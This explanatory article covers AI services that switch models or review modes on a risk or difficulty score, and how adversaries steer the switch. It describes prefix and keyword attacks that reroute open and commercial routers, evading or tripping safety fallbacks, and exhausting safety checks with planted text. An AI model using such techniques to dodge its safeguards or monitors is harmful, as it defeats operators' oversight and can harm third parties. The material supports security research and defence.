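# AI systems that switch modes on a risk estimate, and how adversaries can steer the switch

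## What is a mode-switching AI system, and why would anyone want to steer it?

A mode-switching AI system has several ways of handling a request, called modes, and picks among them while it runs. One mode might be a large, expensive language model and another a small, cheap one. A mode can also be a set of permissions, or a level of review, such as a person reading the answer before it goes out. The system picks a mode by computing a number about the request and comparing it with a fixed value.

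Operators build such systems mostly to save money and to contain risk. Many requests are easy, and a small model often answers them as well as a large one. *When Efficiency Backfires* (Sun, Chen and Li, 2026) cites reported savings of up to 98.3 percent for FrugalGPT, an early system of this sort, compared with a single strong model, with only a minor loss of quality. To contain risk, a company may want its best model to help with chemistry homework but not to handle requests that look like weapons work. In both cases, anyone who can change the estimate can choose the mode. Steering means doing so deliberately, to make the system enter, leave or stay in a mode that suits the person steering it.

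### Mode, score and threshold

Suppose a service has two models, A and B. For each request x, a small program computes a score S(x). If S(x) is below a threshold τ, the service sends the request to A; otherwise it sends it to B. *Rerouting LLM Routers* (Shafran, Schuster and colleagues, 2025) studies this rule with a cheap, weak model as A and an expensive, strong one as B. Its score estimates how difficult the request is. If the score estimates risk instead, B becomes the restrictive mode, in which the system does less or checks more.

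The risk score is separate from the mode it triggers. *STARS* (2026), a proposal for auditing AI agents (systems in which a language model carries out tasks with software tools), treats a continuous risk score between 0 and 1 as primary. The policy that acts on the score, such as pausing for a second review, is secondary. An operator can therefore change how often a mode comes on by moving the threshold τ, without retraining anything.

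Many operators choose τ to fit a budget. They decide what share of requests may go to B, run a sample of typical traffic through the scoring program and take the value that produces that share. In *RerouteGuard*, Zhang, Xu and colleagues (2026) set the thresholds of four such programs so that half the requests would go to the strong model. On the same 72 open-ended questions, the threshold was about 0.51 for one program and about 0.11 for another, so a score of 0.3 would count as easy on the first and hard on the second. The gap between S(x) and τ matters to an adversary because a request that scores near the threshold needs only a small change in score to cross it.

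### Four designs

*Dynamic Model Routing and Cascading for Efficient LLM Inference* (Moslem and Kelleher, 2026) sorts these systems by when they make the decision, what information they use and how they compute it. Timing and information are enough to distinguish the four designs relevant here.

A router picks the model before any model starts to respond. It bases the choice on the request's length, vocabulary and resemblance to earlier requests. It may also use facts about the available models, such as their price and speed.

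A cascade runs a small, cheap model first and then judges its answer. It may consider how confident the model was, whether repeated attempts agree, or how a separate small judging model rates the answer. If the answer looks poor, the cascade escalates the request, which means passing it to a stronger model. Safety classifiers can be arranged the same way, with a cheap first check determining whether to run an expensive second one. *Evaluating Escalation Signals for LLM Routing* (2026) points out that a cascade incurs the cost of the small model on every request, whereas a router avoids that cost when it sends a request to the strong model. If the cascade's measure of confidence needs k sample answers, it incurs the small model's cost k times.

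Writers use "router" loosely. Shafran and colleagues count cascades as one type of router, and programmers use "API router" for a service that merely forwards traffic to model providers. The narrow sense, a component that chooses before an answer exists, is more useful for thinking about steering, because an adversary can influence such a router only through the text of the request.

The third design is fallback on a risk flag. If a classifier finds signs of danger in a request, the system sends it to a less capable or more restricted model. Anthropic does this with some requests to its strongest public models. The switch doesn't depend on difficulty, so even a very easy request can go to B. The mode can also depend on past requests as well as the current one. Under the scheme in OpenAI's *Safety checks*, an organisation whose requests repeatedly reach high risk levels first gets errors and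 a warning, and later loses access.

Finally, a system can escalate to a human. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026), in *Act or Escalate?*, derive the threshold from two costs. Let p be the probability that the system's own decision is right. Passing the case to a person costs c_h in labour. Acting costs nothing if the decision is right and c_e if it is wrong, so the expected cost of acting is (1 − p) × c_e. Escalation is the cheaper option whenever

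(1 − p) × c_e > c_h, or equivalently p < 1 − c_h/c_e.

If an error costs four times as much as the person's time, the system should escalate whenever p falls below 75 percent. This is the running example with the estimated chance of error, 1 − p, as the score, τ = 0.25, and a human instead of model B.

They also show that a constant bias in the estimate of p has the same effect as a shift of the threshold. They are writing about badly calibrated models, but the algebra applies to steering too. An adversary who inflates the system's confidence by ten percentage points effectively lowers the threshold from 75 to 65 percent without changing the value in the configuration file.

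Some operators may not know their system's threshold. When DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju let eight language models decide whether to act or escalate, the accuracy at which a model escalated half the time varied widely. It was about 53 percent for GPT-5-mini and 91 percent for GPT-5-nano, two models of the same family.

The human mode also has limits. *Trust Is Not a Score* (2026), a design for high-risk agents, includes queue length and reviewer load among the conditions for escalation, and makes the system defer or stop if a mandatory review is unavailable. In *Learning to Defer under Expert Drift*, Mou and Wynn (2026) note that most earlier work on handing decisions to experts assumed that their reliability was fixed, although fatigue and cognitive biases make it fluctuate. A flood of borderline cases could therefore make human review less reliable, apart from any effect on the system's mode.

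### Two error rates, and what the attacker knows

A system that relies on a risk score can flag harmless requests or miss harmful ones. The false positive rate is the share of harmless requests that the system flags. Saylor Academy's *Accuracy, Recall, Precision, and Related Metrics* gives it as FP/(FP + TN), where FP is the number of harmless requests flagged and TN the number not flagged. The detection rate is the share of harmful requests that the system flags, or TP/(TP + FN), where TP is the number of harmful requests flagged and FN the number missed. Lowering the threshold raises both rates, according to a course page from EPFL, a Swiss technical university.

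Suppose 100 of 10,000 requests are harmful. At some threshold, the system flags 70 of them and 99 of the 9,900 harmless requests, which gives a detection rate of 70 percent and a false positive rate of 1 percent. More than half of the flagged requests are harmless because harmless requests are so much more common. Lowering the threshold until the system catches 90 of the harmful requests might raise the false positive rate to 5 percent, or 495 harmless requests.

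Both figures describe ordinary traffic, but an adversary looks for requests that the system scores wrongly. A false positive rate of 1 percent on a test set therefore doesn't limit how often a determined attacker can produce a false positive. Zhang, Xiong and Mao (2024), in *LLM Safeguard is a Double-Edged Sword*, observe that research on jailbreaks (inputs that get a model to produce what its safeguards should block) has concentrated on false negatives, the harmful requests that slip through. They study the reverse, in which an attacker exploits false positives so that a safeguard blocks a legitimate user. This is tripping, which means steering a system into its restrictive mode to deny someone its use.

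How well such a search works depends partly on what the attacker knows. The US standards agency NIST (2025) defines a white-box attack as one in which the attacker has full knowledge of the system, including its training data and model architecture. In a black-box attack, the attacker has little or no knowledge of the system but may be able to query it. Gray-box attacks fall in between. Full knowledge is a strong assumption, and researchers make it mainly to test a system against the worst case.

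Researchers use "black-box" for quite different situations, so results under that label are not always comparable. For Shafran and colleagues, a black-box attacker does not interact with the target before the attack and works from a substitute router instead. The black-box attacker of Sun and colleagues can query the real system and observe its answers, response times and cost. This access is a considerable advantage, since a slower or more expensive reply can reveal which mode produced it.

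### Control-plane integrity

In computer networking, the control plane is the part of a network that determines where traffic goes. Shafran and colleagues borrow the term for whatever orchestrates one or more language models. Informally, a system has control-plane integrity if adversarial inputs cannot subvert the decision about which model runs.

The formal version starts from a record. Send the system a sequence of inputs x₁, …, x_q, and write i_j for the model that handled x_j. The designer's intentions take the form of a policy P. This is a predicate, meaning a statement that is either true or false, over the full list of pairs (x₁, i₁), …, (x_q, i_q). Their example is a budget:

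P is true if (number of requests that went to B) / q ≤ ε.

The adversary wins by producing inputs that make P false. With ε = 0.2 and 1,000 requests, the policy allows up to 200 requests to go to model B. If an adversary gets 230 sent to model B, the policy has failed, regardless of the quality of the answers. For a system that calls several models in turn, such as a cascade, P is evaluated on a transcript that records which model was called each time and the text it received.

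A policy of this kind judges the whole list of requests, so it can be violated even when no single request looks wrong. Honest users who ask unusually hard questions one afternoon could also exceed the budget. The predicate detects that the flow of requests has left its intended bounds, but showing that someone caused this deliberately takes further evidence.

The definition comes with an easy and a hard version of the adversary's task. In the unconstrained version any inputs will do, which suits someone who only wants to run up a bill. In the other, input adaptation, the adversary starts from given inputs and has to find altered ones that break the policy under some competing constraint, for instance that the answers stay close to what they would have been. Anyone who actually wants to use the answers faces the hard version. (It is feasible against several existing routers, as experiments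 have shown.)

Shafran and colleagues concentrate on cost, but a safety policy can take the same form, such as "no request for help with a weapon goes to the unrestricted model". An operator can check the budget by counting from the logs. Checking the safety policy is harder because the operator needs to know which requests really were about weapons, and the system's only measure of that is its own score, which the adversary has been moving.

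The familiar attack on a machine-learning system is evasion, in which an adversary finds a small change to the input that changes the output, so that a spam filter passes spam. A control-plane adversary instead tries to change the path a request takes, and the output may be entirely correct. For example, a user might disguise a trivial sum so that the expensive model answers it. The user gets the right answer, but the operator pays several times as much, and quality checks on the answers would not detect the problem.

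Sun and colleagues see less novelty here, arguing that steering a router largely reduces to the well-studied problem of attacking a single model, in this case a small classifier. They have a point about technique, since Shafran and colleagues say they use evasion methods against the scoring function. The separate definition is still useful because it specifies what counts as a loss. An operator who tests only the accuracy of the final answers, or only whether the strong model resists manipulation, will not measure whether the policy held. Steering can also make ordinary evasion easier by diverting a request from the model that would have recognised it as malicious.

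### What an adversary gains

The simplest motive is to get more than one has paid for. Suppose an application's operator charges users one cent per request, while using the strong model directly would cost them five. That price makes sense only if most requests go to the cheap model. A user who steers every request to the strong model gains four cents each time, and the operator covers the difference. Shafran and colleagues call this arbitrage. Someone else may have no interest in the answers and only want to leave the operator with a ruinous bill. Sun and colleagues note that forcing the most expensive path at scale can resemble a denial-of-service attack, because it uses up capacity that other users share.

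An adversary can steer the system down to a weaker model to spoil a victim's answers, and the victim has difficulty noticing that a weaker model wrote them. A user can also steer it down to get something that the stronger model would refuse. In the pair of models that Zhang and colleagues used for *RerouteGuard*, 250 harmful prompts succeeded about 10 percent of the time against the stronger model and 76 percent of the time against the weaker one, before any steering.

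| Direction of steering | What the adversary gets | Who bears the cost | Who is placed to do it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Up to a costlier model | Better answers at someone else's expense | The application's operator | The user |
| Up to a costlier model | Inflated bills, slower service | The operator and other users | The user; someone altering requests in transit |
| Down to a weaker model | Worse answers for a victim | The victim | Someone altering requests in transit; the author of a document that the system reads |
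| Down to a weaker model | Weaker safeguards | Whoever the output harms | The user |
| Staying out of the restrictive mode | Full capability without the extra checks | Whoever the output harms | The user; the author of a document that the system reads |
| Tripping the restrictive mode | Loss of service for a chosen target | The target | The author of a document; someone altering requests in transit; another customer on the same account |

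"Down" needs careful interpretation when the restrictive mode is a less capable model. Falling back to such a model protects people if it lacks the dangerous skill, but a cost-saving router may send a request to a model that is skilled enough to do harm and just worse at refusing. The last two rows of the table also depend on the same threshold in opposite ways, since raising it makes the restrictive mode harder to trigger but easier to avoid.

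### Who can act

The user is the obvious candidate to steer the switch, because they write the request and a router bases its choice on little else. NIST calls this query access, the ability to submit inputs of one's choice.

Many systems also read web pages, e-mails and files on the user's behalf. The people who write that material have what NIST calls resource control, the ability to modify what the model takes in while it runs, and they don't need an account with the service. *From Shield to Target* (2026) reports that text planted in material an agent fetches can keep the agent's safety check busy for long periods, and that some systems let actions through unchecked when the check runs out of resources.

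A third possibility is a middleman between the user and the model. Zhang and colleagues assume one for two of the threats in *RerouteGuard*, higher costs and worse answers, in which the person who sends the request is the victim. The assumption is plausible because many developers reach models through an intermediary that manages keys and billing. *The Proxy Knows Too Much* (2026) stresses that the intermediary can read the full request and response in plain text. A measurement study cited by *Where Is the Cost of Third-Party API Routers in Agentic Software Development?* (2026) found that 9 of 428 such intermediaries injected malicious tool calls (instructions that make an agent run something) and 18 abused credentials that passed through them. These figures are evidence that dishonest middlemen exist, but not that any has steered a mode. An attacker can also intervene earlier by tampering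 with the prompt template stored on the victim's computer, which Zhang and colleagues consider as one route to tripping.

The last actor is another customer who shares something with the victim, such as an account. According to OpenAI's *Cybersecurity checks*, a whole organisation can lose access to certain models when suspicious activity passes a set threshold, if it has not labelled its end users individually. One person's behaviour can therefore change the mode for colleagues who did nothing suspicious.

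The mode switch may also be in the software that routes requests to models. In *Cooldown Landmines*, Gao, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied LiteLLM, a widely available gateway that spreads many customers' requests over a shared pool of model servers. When a server appears to fail, the gateway stops sending it any customer's requests for a while. In their test, one customer sent two requests that the gateway refused because they exceeded that customer's quota. This was enough to push another customer onto a backup model, even though the servers involved were working normally and had never received the two requests.

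The prompts in those requests were all harmless, and their wording didn't matter. The attacker changed a number that recorded failures and was shared between unrelated customers. The basic definition of control-plane integrity considers each request separately, but Shafran and colleagues note that it extends easily to a controller that remembers earlier requests. The gateway is such a controller, and one customer can change its memory in a way that determines how it handles another customer's requests.

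## How do the large AI services switch modes today?

Anthropic and OpenAI both publish rules for switching a request out of its normal mode. The rules differ most in scope. In Anthropic's apps, a flag moves one conversation to a weaker model. OpenAI's newer rules can apply to a whole account or organisation, so one person's flagged work can slow or stop unrelated requests.

### Anthropic's classifiers

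Claude Fable 5.2, released in November 2026, is Anthropic's most capable publicly available model for technical work. It is the same underlying model as Claude Mythos 5.2, which organisations have to apply to use, according to Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026). Fable has added safeguards for cybersecurity and biology. The public model therefore still has the abilities that worry Anthropic, and the mode switch has to keep people from reaching them. Besides using the switch, Anthropic trains the model to decline dangerous requests and analyses past use for patterns of misuse, according to its *Redeploying Fable 5*.

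The switch relies on classifiers, which are smaller AI systems that look for a dangerous request or a dangerous output. A help article for two slightly older versions, Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Fable 5*, lists the subjects that set them off:

- offensive cybersecurity, such as building malware or tools for an attack
- much of the biology that could serve either medicine or weapons, including virology, toxicology and drug design
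- distillation, in which someone extracts a model's outputs or reasoning in order to train another model
- a narrow set of tasks in building frontier language models, such as designing specialised chips

When a classifier flags a request, the system reruns it on a model from Anthropic's Opus line. In most Claude apps, Fable 5.2's flagged cybersecurity requests go to Opus 4.8 and its flagged biology requests go to Opus 5, according to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5.2*.

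The Opus models' own switching rules help explain why there are two destinations. Anthropic's *Why Claude switched models in your conversation with Opus 5* explains that Opus 5 falls back to Opus 4.8 on riskier cybersecurity requests, such as generating exploits. A flagged cybersecurity request sent from Fable to Opus 5 could therefore trigger a second switch. In biology, Anthropic judges Opus 5 less capable than Fable 5 at the long research tasks that create the greatest danger, so Opus 5 has no biology fallback. The newer Opus 5.5 is better at biology and has a biology fallback to Opus 5.

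Anthropic decides separately for each model and subject which questions trigger a switch, based on what that model could add to a harmful project. The same question can therefore trigger a switch on one model and get a normal answer from another. For example, Opus 5.5 might pass a virology question to Opus 5, which would not pass it on but could still refuse it under its own safeguards.

AI services also handle cybersecurity requests with more than two modes. SecurityBrief UK reported that Anthropic sorts these requests into prohibited, high-risk dual-use, low-risk dual-use and benign ("dual-use" work can help or harm). Each group gets its own response, such as allowing, monitoring or blocking. This is closer to a scale with several thresholds than to the single τ of the earlier example.

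### What the classifiers read

The checks cover everything the model reads, including its memory of earlier conversations, web search results, files and material from connected services. Anthropic warns users that content they didn't type can trigger a block. Suppose someone asks Claude to summarise a folder of documents, and one of them contains working exploit code. The request is innocent, but the score also depends on what the documents contain. The user may not know which document caused the switch.

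Text may not be the only input to the decision. Anthropic mentions "a range of account trust signals" when describing its efforts to flag fewer legitimate requests to the Opus models, but it doesn't list them. If these signals affect the decision, two people who send identical words could get different modes. That would make the switch harder to study from outside, because a tester's results would depend partly on their account.

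A flag can also come after the answer has started. According to Anthropic's developer documentation, *Refusals and fallback*, on a streaming connection, which delivers an answer piece by piece, the fallback model continues from the text the strong model has already written. On a connection that delivers the answer all at once, the system discards the partial answer and the fallback model starts again. In both cases, the score reflects the user's request and also the beginning of the strong model's answer, which is evidence a router never has.

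### Moving the biology boundary

Anthropic's biology classifier is the best-documented case of a company changing how often its system switches modes. *Improving Fable 5's biology safeguards* (2026) explains that Anthropic launched Fable 5 with almost all biology queries blocked, knowing that this would frustrate legitimate users, rather than delay the model for weeks or months while researchers refined the classifier. The company judged that misuse in biology could be catastrophic and that a false positive harms a user much less, since Opus 5 still answers the query.

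The post describes the boundary as having a safety margin, made up of very probably harmless requests that the classifier still blocks. This margin was very wide at launch. Over several weeks, Anthropic rewrote the classifier's "constitution", its rules for what to block and what to permit, and asked experts inside and outside the company for comments. It then generated new training data from the rules and retrained the classifier. In the company's tests, the August 2026 update cut biology fallbacks by about 85 percent.

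Raising the threshold would also have reduced fallbacks, but the classifier would have missed more harmful requests. Retraining changes the scores, so it can in principle reduce false positives without losing detections. Anthropic checked that the new classifier would "still generally trigger" on harmful and dual-use research. But it gave no detection rate for either the old or new classifier, so it is unclear whether the 85 percent reduction in inconvenience came with any loss of protection.

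The figure is also hard to convert into a share of use. The update would leave biology fallbacks in 3 of every 1,000 sessions if there had been 20 before, but in fewer than one if there had been 2. Anthropic's product page for Fable 5.2 doesn't give the share of sessions that fall back, and the only guidance in the help article is to expect "high fallback rates" in cybersecurity. Fortune (2026) reported Anthropic's estimate that about 0.03 percent of traffic would meet a separate restriction, which weakened Fable 5's answers at launch without a visible switch.

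After the update, Fable 5 still sent requests about virology, toxicology and molecular design to Opus 5, and Anthropic described Fable 5 as not yet usable for professional biology research or drug development. A working virologist would therefore usually have received answers from the fallback model, Opus 5.

### How long a fallback lasts

In the apps, a conversation that switches to Opus stays there until the user selects Fable again. Anthropic labels the new answer with the name of the model that wrote it. The user can switch back immediately, but the classifiers read the whole conversation, so the original request can trigger them again. Anthropic suggests editing the earlier message before retrying.

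Users can also turn automatic switching off. The conversation then pauses when a request is flagged, and the user chooses whether to edit the request or send it to a weaker model. The setting does not affect whether a request is flagged. Users who think a flag was mistaken can send feedback, which Anthropic uses to refine the classifiers. People with legitimate security or biology work can apply for verified access.

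Developers who use the models through Anthropic's programming interface (API) get different defaults. A flagged request returns a refusal, usually with a category such as "cyber" or "bio", and no other model runs unless the developer has set up a fallback. The developer can accept Anthropic's recommended destination for each category or name up to three models in order. For Fable 5, Fable 5.1 and Opus 5.5, Anthropic's *Fallback credit* lists Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 as the only permitted targets. Some categories have no recommended destination. For instance, a request for the model to write out its internal reasoning stays refused.

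When a conversation on the API falls back to a weaker model, Anthropic's servers keep a record of this for about an hour. During that time, later requests in the conversation go straight to the weaker model, provided they also allow fallback. Anthropic calls this sticky routing and justifies it by cost, since the stronger model would predictably decline each turn again. If a customer-service conversation falls back at its fourth message, the fifth and sixth will normally go to the weaker model even if they are about a delivery date. This routing isn't strictly guaranteed, so developers have to allow for the stronger model being tried again at any time.

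The memory belongs to the developer's organisation. It records the name of the model that answered under a hash, a short code computed from the start of the conversation. On this description, a fallback in one conversation shouldn't switch the organisation's other conversations unless they begin with the same text. This memory is much narrower than the one in the LiteLLM gateway, where a failure count affected unrelated customers.

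Developers can also handle the retry in their own software, using a component that Anthropic supplies. The developer then keeps the record of which model accepted the conversation and decides how widely to share it. Anthropic advises against controlling fallback through a shared flag or global setting, because it can get out of sync and leave some requests without a fallback.

Fallback on the API also needs spare capacity. If the weaker model has reached its rate limit (the cap on how much a customer may use it in a given time), the system returns the refusal instead of an answer. Anthropic tells developers to plan capacity for the number of refusals they expect, since otherwise "fallbacks degrade to refusals under load". A burst of flagged requests could therefore leave other users of the same application with refusals instead of answers from the weaker model.

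In a multi-agent system, agents can run in different modes. Hyrax (2026) quotes Anthropic's guidance that only the sub-agent that gets a refusal falls back to Opus, while the rest of the session stays on Fable 5. An agent that plans a software project might run on the strong model while the one that tests its security runs on the weak one. The session then has no single mode, so an operator who wants to check a policy on modes has to record which model handles each call.

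### OpenAI's routers for difficulty and distress

OpenAI's best-known switch sorted requests by difficulty. In August 2025, the company launched GPT-5 in ChatGPT with a router that chose between a fast model and a slower reasoning model, which works through a problem at length before answering. The choice depended on the type of conversation, its complexity, the tools it needed and any explicit request from the user. OpenAI told people they could ask the system to think hard, so a mild form of steering was part of the design. It also kept training the router on users' behaviour, including when they switched models by hand.

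The day after the launch, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said the automatic switch had been broken for part of the day and that this had made GPT-5 seem much less capable. In December 2025 the company removed the automatic switch for free users and subscribers to its cheapest plan. They got the fast model by default but could still choose the reasoning model.

From September 2025, ChatGPT had a second switch for sensitive conversations, such as those with signs of acute distress. OpenAI sent messages in these conversations to a reasoning model, whichever model the user had selected, because it said such models follow safety guidelines more consistently. The system made this decision for each message, so a later message on an ordinary subject could go back to the user's selected model.

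This switch works in the opposite direction to Anthropic's, which responds to a high risk score by switching to a weaker model, because a more capable one is more dangerous when someone asks for help with a weapon. Here the danger is a careless answer to someone in distress, so a high score leads to a model that takes more care. A person who deliberately triggers the distress switch gets a slower model that may also be better at other things.

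### OpenAI's cybersecurity switches

In February 2026 OpenAI released GPT-5.3-Codex, a programming model and the first it rated "high" for cybersecurity under its own risk framework (Fortune, 2026). OpenAI's *Trusted Access for Cyber* describes automated monitors that look for signs of suspicious activity, and warns that people doing legitimate security work may be affected while OpenAI calibrates the monitors. According to ThreatCluster's *Launch of Cyber Safety Measures for GPT-5.3-Codex Model*, an automated summary of OpenAI's documentation, OpenAI sent high-risk requests to the less capable GPT-5.2.

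The rerouting seems to have lasted beyond a single request. In *Codex CLI Cyber Safety*, Vaughan (2026) advises programmers to send a test message to find out whether the system is rerouting them, and suggests working with another model until the flag is resolved. Neither step would make much sense if the system decided anew for each request.

For GPT-5.6, a later generation, OpenAI replaced model switching with a delay. According to an OpenAI help page, some requests on the API and in Codex, its programming tool, wait while an additional automated check runs. If the answer passes, it continues; if it doesn't, the user is told that the content can't be shown. OpenAI may also let the user retry on GPT-5.6 Luna, a faster and less capable model that doesn't use this check. OpenAI promises that this control won't switch models silently.

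The content of the current request or response can trigger the check. So can a high volume of recent cybersecurity or biology requests that the system classifies as potentially risky. In that case, the check may run on every request the account sends to the two stronger GPT-5.6 models, whatever the subject. OpenAI planned to apply the same rule across Codex and ChatGPT once GPT-5.6 reached ChatGPT. A programmer who spends the morning testing a company's defences in Codex could then find ChatGPT slow to answer a cooking question in the afternoon.

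The account-level check has no fixed length. It ends when recent activity no longer meets OpenAI's criteria and a temporary period has run out, but new risky activity extends that period. A security researcher who keeps working normally may therefore stay in the restrictive mode, while someone who stops for a while leaves it. Clicking the thumbs-down button sends feedback but doesn't lift the check. To report repeated mistakes, users have to contact support with details such as the time and the exact message they saw.

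OpenAI's API has separate rules for models rated High or Critical for cybersecurity, including GPT-5.6 Cyber and GPT-6 Cyber. If suspicious activity passes a threshold, OpenAI may temporarily revoke access, and requests then return an error instead of going to a substitute model. The company refers to a seven-day period, and customers who want access back sooner have to contact support.

Developers can attach a safety identifier, a code unique to each end user, to the requests they send. OpenAI can then revoke access for the one user concerned rather than the whole organisation, and says it does so after human review and warnings. Its documentation mentions no warning before it revokes a whole organisation's access.

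OpenAI runs an extra check on each request from organisations with a zero-data-retention agreement, under which it doesn't keep their traffic. A single suspicious request can return an error, even partway through an answer. OpenAI presumably added this check because it has less history to review for these customers. It can still cut off a user or the whole organisation if enough suspicious activity accumulates.

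The companies don't publish thresholds for any of these rules. They name the subjects and in some cases the periods, but a customer can't work out how many flagged requests will make an organisation lose its access, or how close an ordinary security question is to the threshold.

| Service | Trigger | What happens | How long it lasts | How to undo or appeal it |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude apps with Fable | Flagged content in anything the model reads or writes | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity, Opus 5 for biology | The rest of the conversation (rule documented for Fable 5 and 5.1) | The user switches back; feedback to Anthropic |
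| Claude apps with Opus 5.5 | The same kind of flag, with a boundary set for this model | Opus 4.8 for cybersecurity; Opus 5 for biology and frontier model development | The rest of the conversation | The user switches back; feedback to Anthropic |
| Claude API | A classifier declines the request | A refusal, or a permitted fallback model if the developer has set one up | About an hour for a conversation that has fallen back on Anthropic's servers | The developer changes the request or the fallback settings |
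| ChatGPT's GPT-5 router (2025) | Estimated difficulty, need for tools, the user's explicit wish | The fast model or the reasoning model | Decided as the conversation goes on | The user chooses a model by hand |
| ChatGPT's sensitive-conversation routing (from September 2025) | Signs of acute distress and similar content | A reasoning model | One message at a time | A later message gets a new decision |
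| GPT-5.3-Codex | Signs of suspicious cybersecurity activity | GPT-5.2 | Apparently until the flag is resolved | Feedback; an application for verified access |
| GPT-5.6 in Codex | Risky content, or a high volume of recent risky requests | An additional check; an optional retry on GPT-5.6 Luna | One request, or an account-wide period that new activity extends | OpenAI's support |
| OpenAI API, cybersecurity models | Suspicious activity above a threshold | Errors and loss of access, for one user or the whole organisation | A seven-day period | OpenAI's support |

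## How easily can a router be pushed to a different model?

The companies behind these services keep their scoring programs secret, so most measurements of steering come from routers that anyone can download. Adding a few nonsense words before a question was usually enough to move those routers up to the strong model. Moving them down to the weak model worked less reliably. Researchers also tested three commercial routers, and one was fairly hard to steer.

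### How four routers compute a score

*RouteLLM* (Ong, Almahairi and colleagues, 2024) presented the four routers that most of these experiments use. Their training data came mainly from Chatbot Arena, a website where people put a question to two anonymous models and vote for the better answer. Each router's score is its estimate of the probability that the strong model's answer would win such a vote, and the routers differ in how they make that estimate.

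The similarity router does no training in advance. It converts the new question into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and computes its similarity S to every past question. Each past vote gets a weight of 10^(1 + S). The router then finds the strength ratings for the two models, ξ_s and ξ_w, that best fit the weighted votes, and the score is

1 / (1 + e^(ξ_w − ξ_s)).

Equal ratings give a score of 0.5. Under this weighting, a past question with a similarity of 1 counts only ten times as much as one with a similarity of 0, so tens of thousands of loosely related votes influence every score. This probably explains why the scores are so close together. Zhang and colleagues measured this router's median score on four quite different sets of questions, and it was always between 0.220 and 0.229.

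The matrix factorisation router uses a technique from film recommendation, with questions in place of viewers and models in place of films. It learns a function δ(M, q) that estimates how well model M would answer question q. The score is σ(δ(strong, q) − δ(weak, q)), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z)) turns any number into a value between 0 and 1. If the strong model's estimate is higher by 1, the score is about 0.73.

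The other two routers are language models. One is BERT, a small model that Ong and colleagues retrained on the votes to output the probability directly. The other, the LLM scorer, is a version of Llama 3 with 8 billion parameters. According to Zhang and colleagues, it estimates how likely the weak model's answer is to deserve each rating from 1 to 5. Its score is the total probability of the ratings below 4.

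In a cascade, the attacker can instead target the first model's confidence. *Forced Deferral* (Liu, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) shows that altered images can lower it.

### A threshold that fits only one kind of traffic

Shafran and colleagues turned these scores into decisions by setting thresholds, each chosen to send about half of a sample of ordinary questions to the strong model. They set twelve, one for each combination of the four routers and three sets of test questions: MT-Bench (open-ended questions), MMLU (multiple-choice questions) and GSM8K (school maths problems).

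One threshold did not work for every kind of question. With thresholds set on a sample of Chatbot Arena conversations, the routers sent about 98 percent of multiple-choice and maths questions to the strong model, even without an attack. These questions differed in kind from those in the sample, and the routers scored nearly all of them above the threshold. An operator whose customers start using a chatbot for homework could lose control of its budget in the same way.

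### One prefix for every question

Shafran and colleagues then looked for text that would raise the score of any question placed after it. They started with ten identical tokens (the word fragments that language models read), tried random replacements and kept those that raised the score. They did this with no question attached so they could use the prefix on any question. In the white-box tests, where they ran the target router themselves, the search took 6 to 31 minutes on one graphics processor, depending on the router.

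The researchers made ten prefixes for each router and tried them on 72 open-ended questions, 100 multiple-choice questions and 100 maths problems. The upgrade rate, the share of questions bound for the weak model that go to the strong one once a prefix is added, ranged from 73 to 100 percent. It was lowest for the LLM scorer on open-ended questions and reached 100 percent for the BERT router on all three sets. No question moved from the strong model to the weak one, so an attacker could add the prefix to every question without guessing where it would otherwise have gone.

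The answers were about as good as before, or better. On open-ended questions, the average mark out of ten hardly changed. On maths problems, the share of correct answers rose from 44–50 percent to 63–67 percent, because the strong model is much better at maths than the weak one. The size of this gain is a little uncertain, since the strong model alone scores only 57 percent in the same paper. To save money, most of the tests used a small model, Llama 3.1 8B, as the "strong" one. In a smaller test with GPT-4 in that role, the maths results rose from 62–68 percent to 85–90 percent.

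The answering model sometimes remarked on the jumbled characters and then answered the question anyway, so answering models can evidently handle noise that misleads a scoring program. Even random tokens, chosen without any search, rerouted between 6 and 97 percent of the questions that would have gone to the weak model, depending on the router and the question set.

### Instructions mostly fail, but topic words work

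More simply, an attacker could write "treat this question as complex" in front of the question. Shafran and colleagues tried four such instructions. On the similarity router, all four moved every open-ended question to the strong model, and one wording moved at least 98 percent of the questions on the BERT router. Most of the other combinations did little or backfired. On the matrix factorisation router, the instructions never moved any question to the strong model. On maths problems, they made this router send the weak model every question it would otherwise have sent to the strong one.

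These scoring programs estimate which past questions a text resembles. They don't follow instructions, and a request for careful treatment may not resemble a hard question. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) still warns that users may write commands to the router into their messages, and advises operators to base the choice of model on trusted information, such as the account type. That warning probably matters most when the router is a general-purpose language model, which does follow instructions.

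Changing the apparent topic is far more effective. In *How Robust Are Router-LLMs?*, Kassem, Schölkopf and Jin (2025) added maths or programming keywords to writing, science and role-play questions that had gone to the weak model. On average, this flipped 98 percent of the routing decisions.

Kassem and colleagues had already found that the routers seemed to respond to topic more than difficulty. Three of the four RouteLLM routers (they left out the similarity router) sent between 98 and 100 percent of one-step arithmetic problems to the strong model, although the weak model could answer them equally well. Two commercial routers from Amazon sent 64 and 70 percent to the stronger model. They suspect that this comes from the training data, where most of the maths and programming examples seem to favour the strong model. Without any steering, the open routers sent more than half of a set of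 harmful prompts to the weaker model.

Deliberate steering is hard to tell from ordinary use, because someone who asks for a poem about a programmer may get the expensive model by accident. An operator who punished every such message would also punish many users who weren't trying to steer the router.

### Routers the attacker has never seen

An outsider usually can't run the target router, so Shafran and colleagues tested prefixes made for one router on the other three. The average upgrade rate was 57 percent on multiple-choice questions and 73 percent on maths problems, but it varied widely between pairs of routers. On the multiple-choice questions, prefixes made for the matrix factorisation router upgraded 82 percent of questions on the similarity router, while prefixes made for the BERT router upgraded only 16 percent on the matrix factorisation router. These rates may overstate an attacker's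 success, because all four routers were trained on the same kind of data.

Commercial routers are a better test of what an outsider can do. In late 2024, Shafran and colleagues tried all 40 prefixes on three of them, using the 72 open-ended questions.

Unify was the easiest to steer consistently. It was configured to send 49 percent of the questions to GPT-4o and the rest to the much cheaper Mixtral 8x7B. The prefixes moved 79 to 91 percent of the Mixtral questions to GPT-4o, depending on which open router the prefixes came from. This raised the cost of the whole set from 13 cents to between 21 and 23 cents, about 1.7 times the original.

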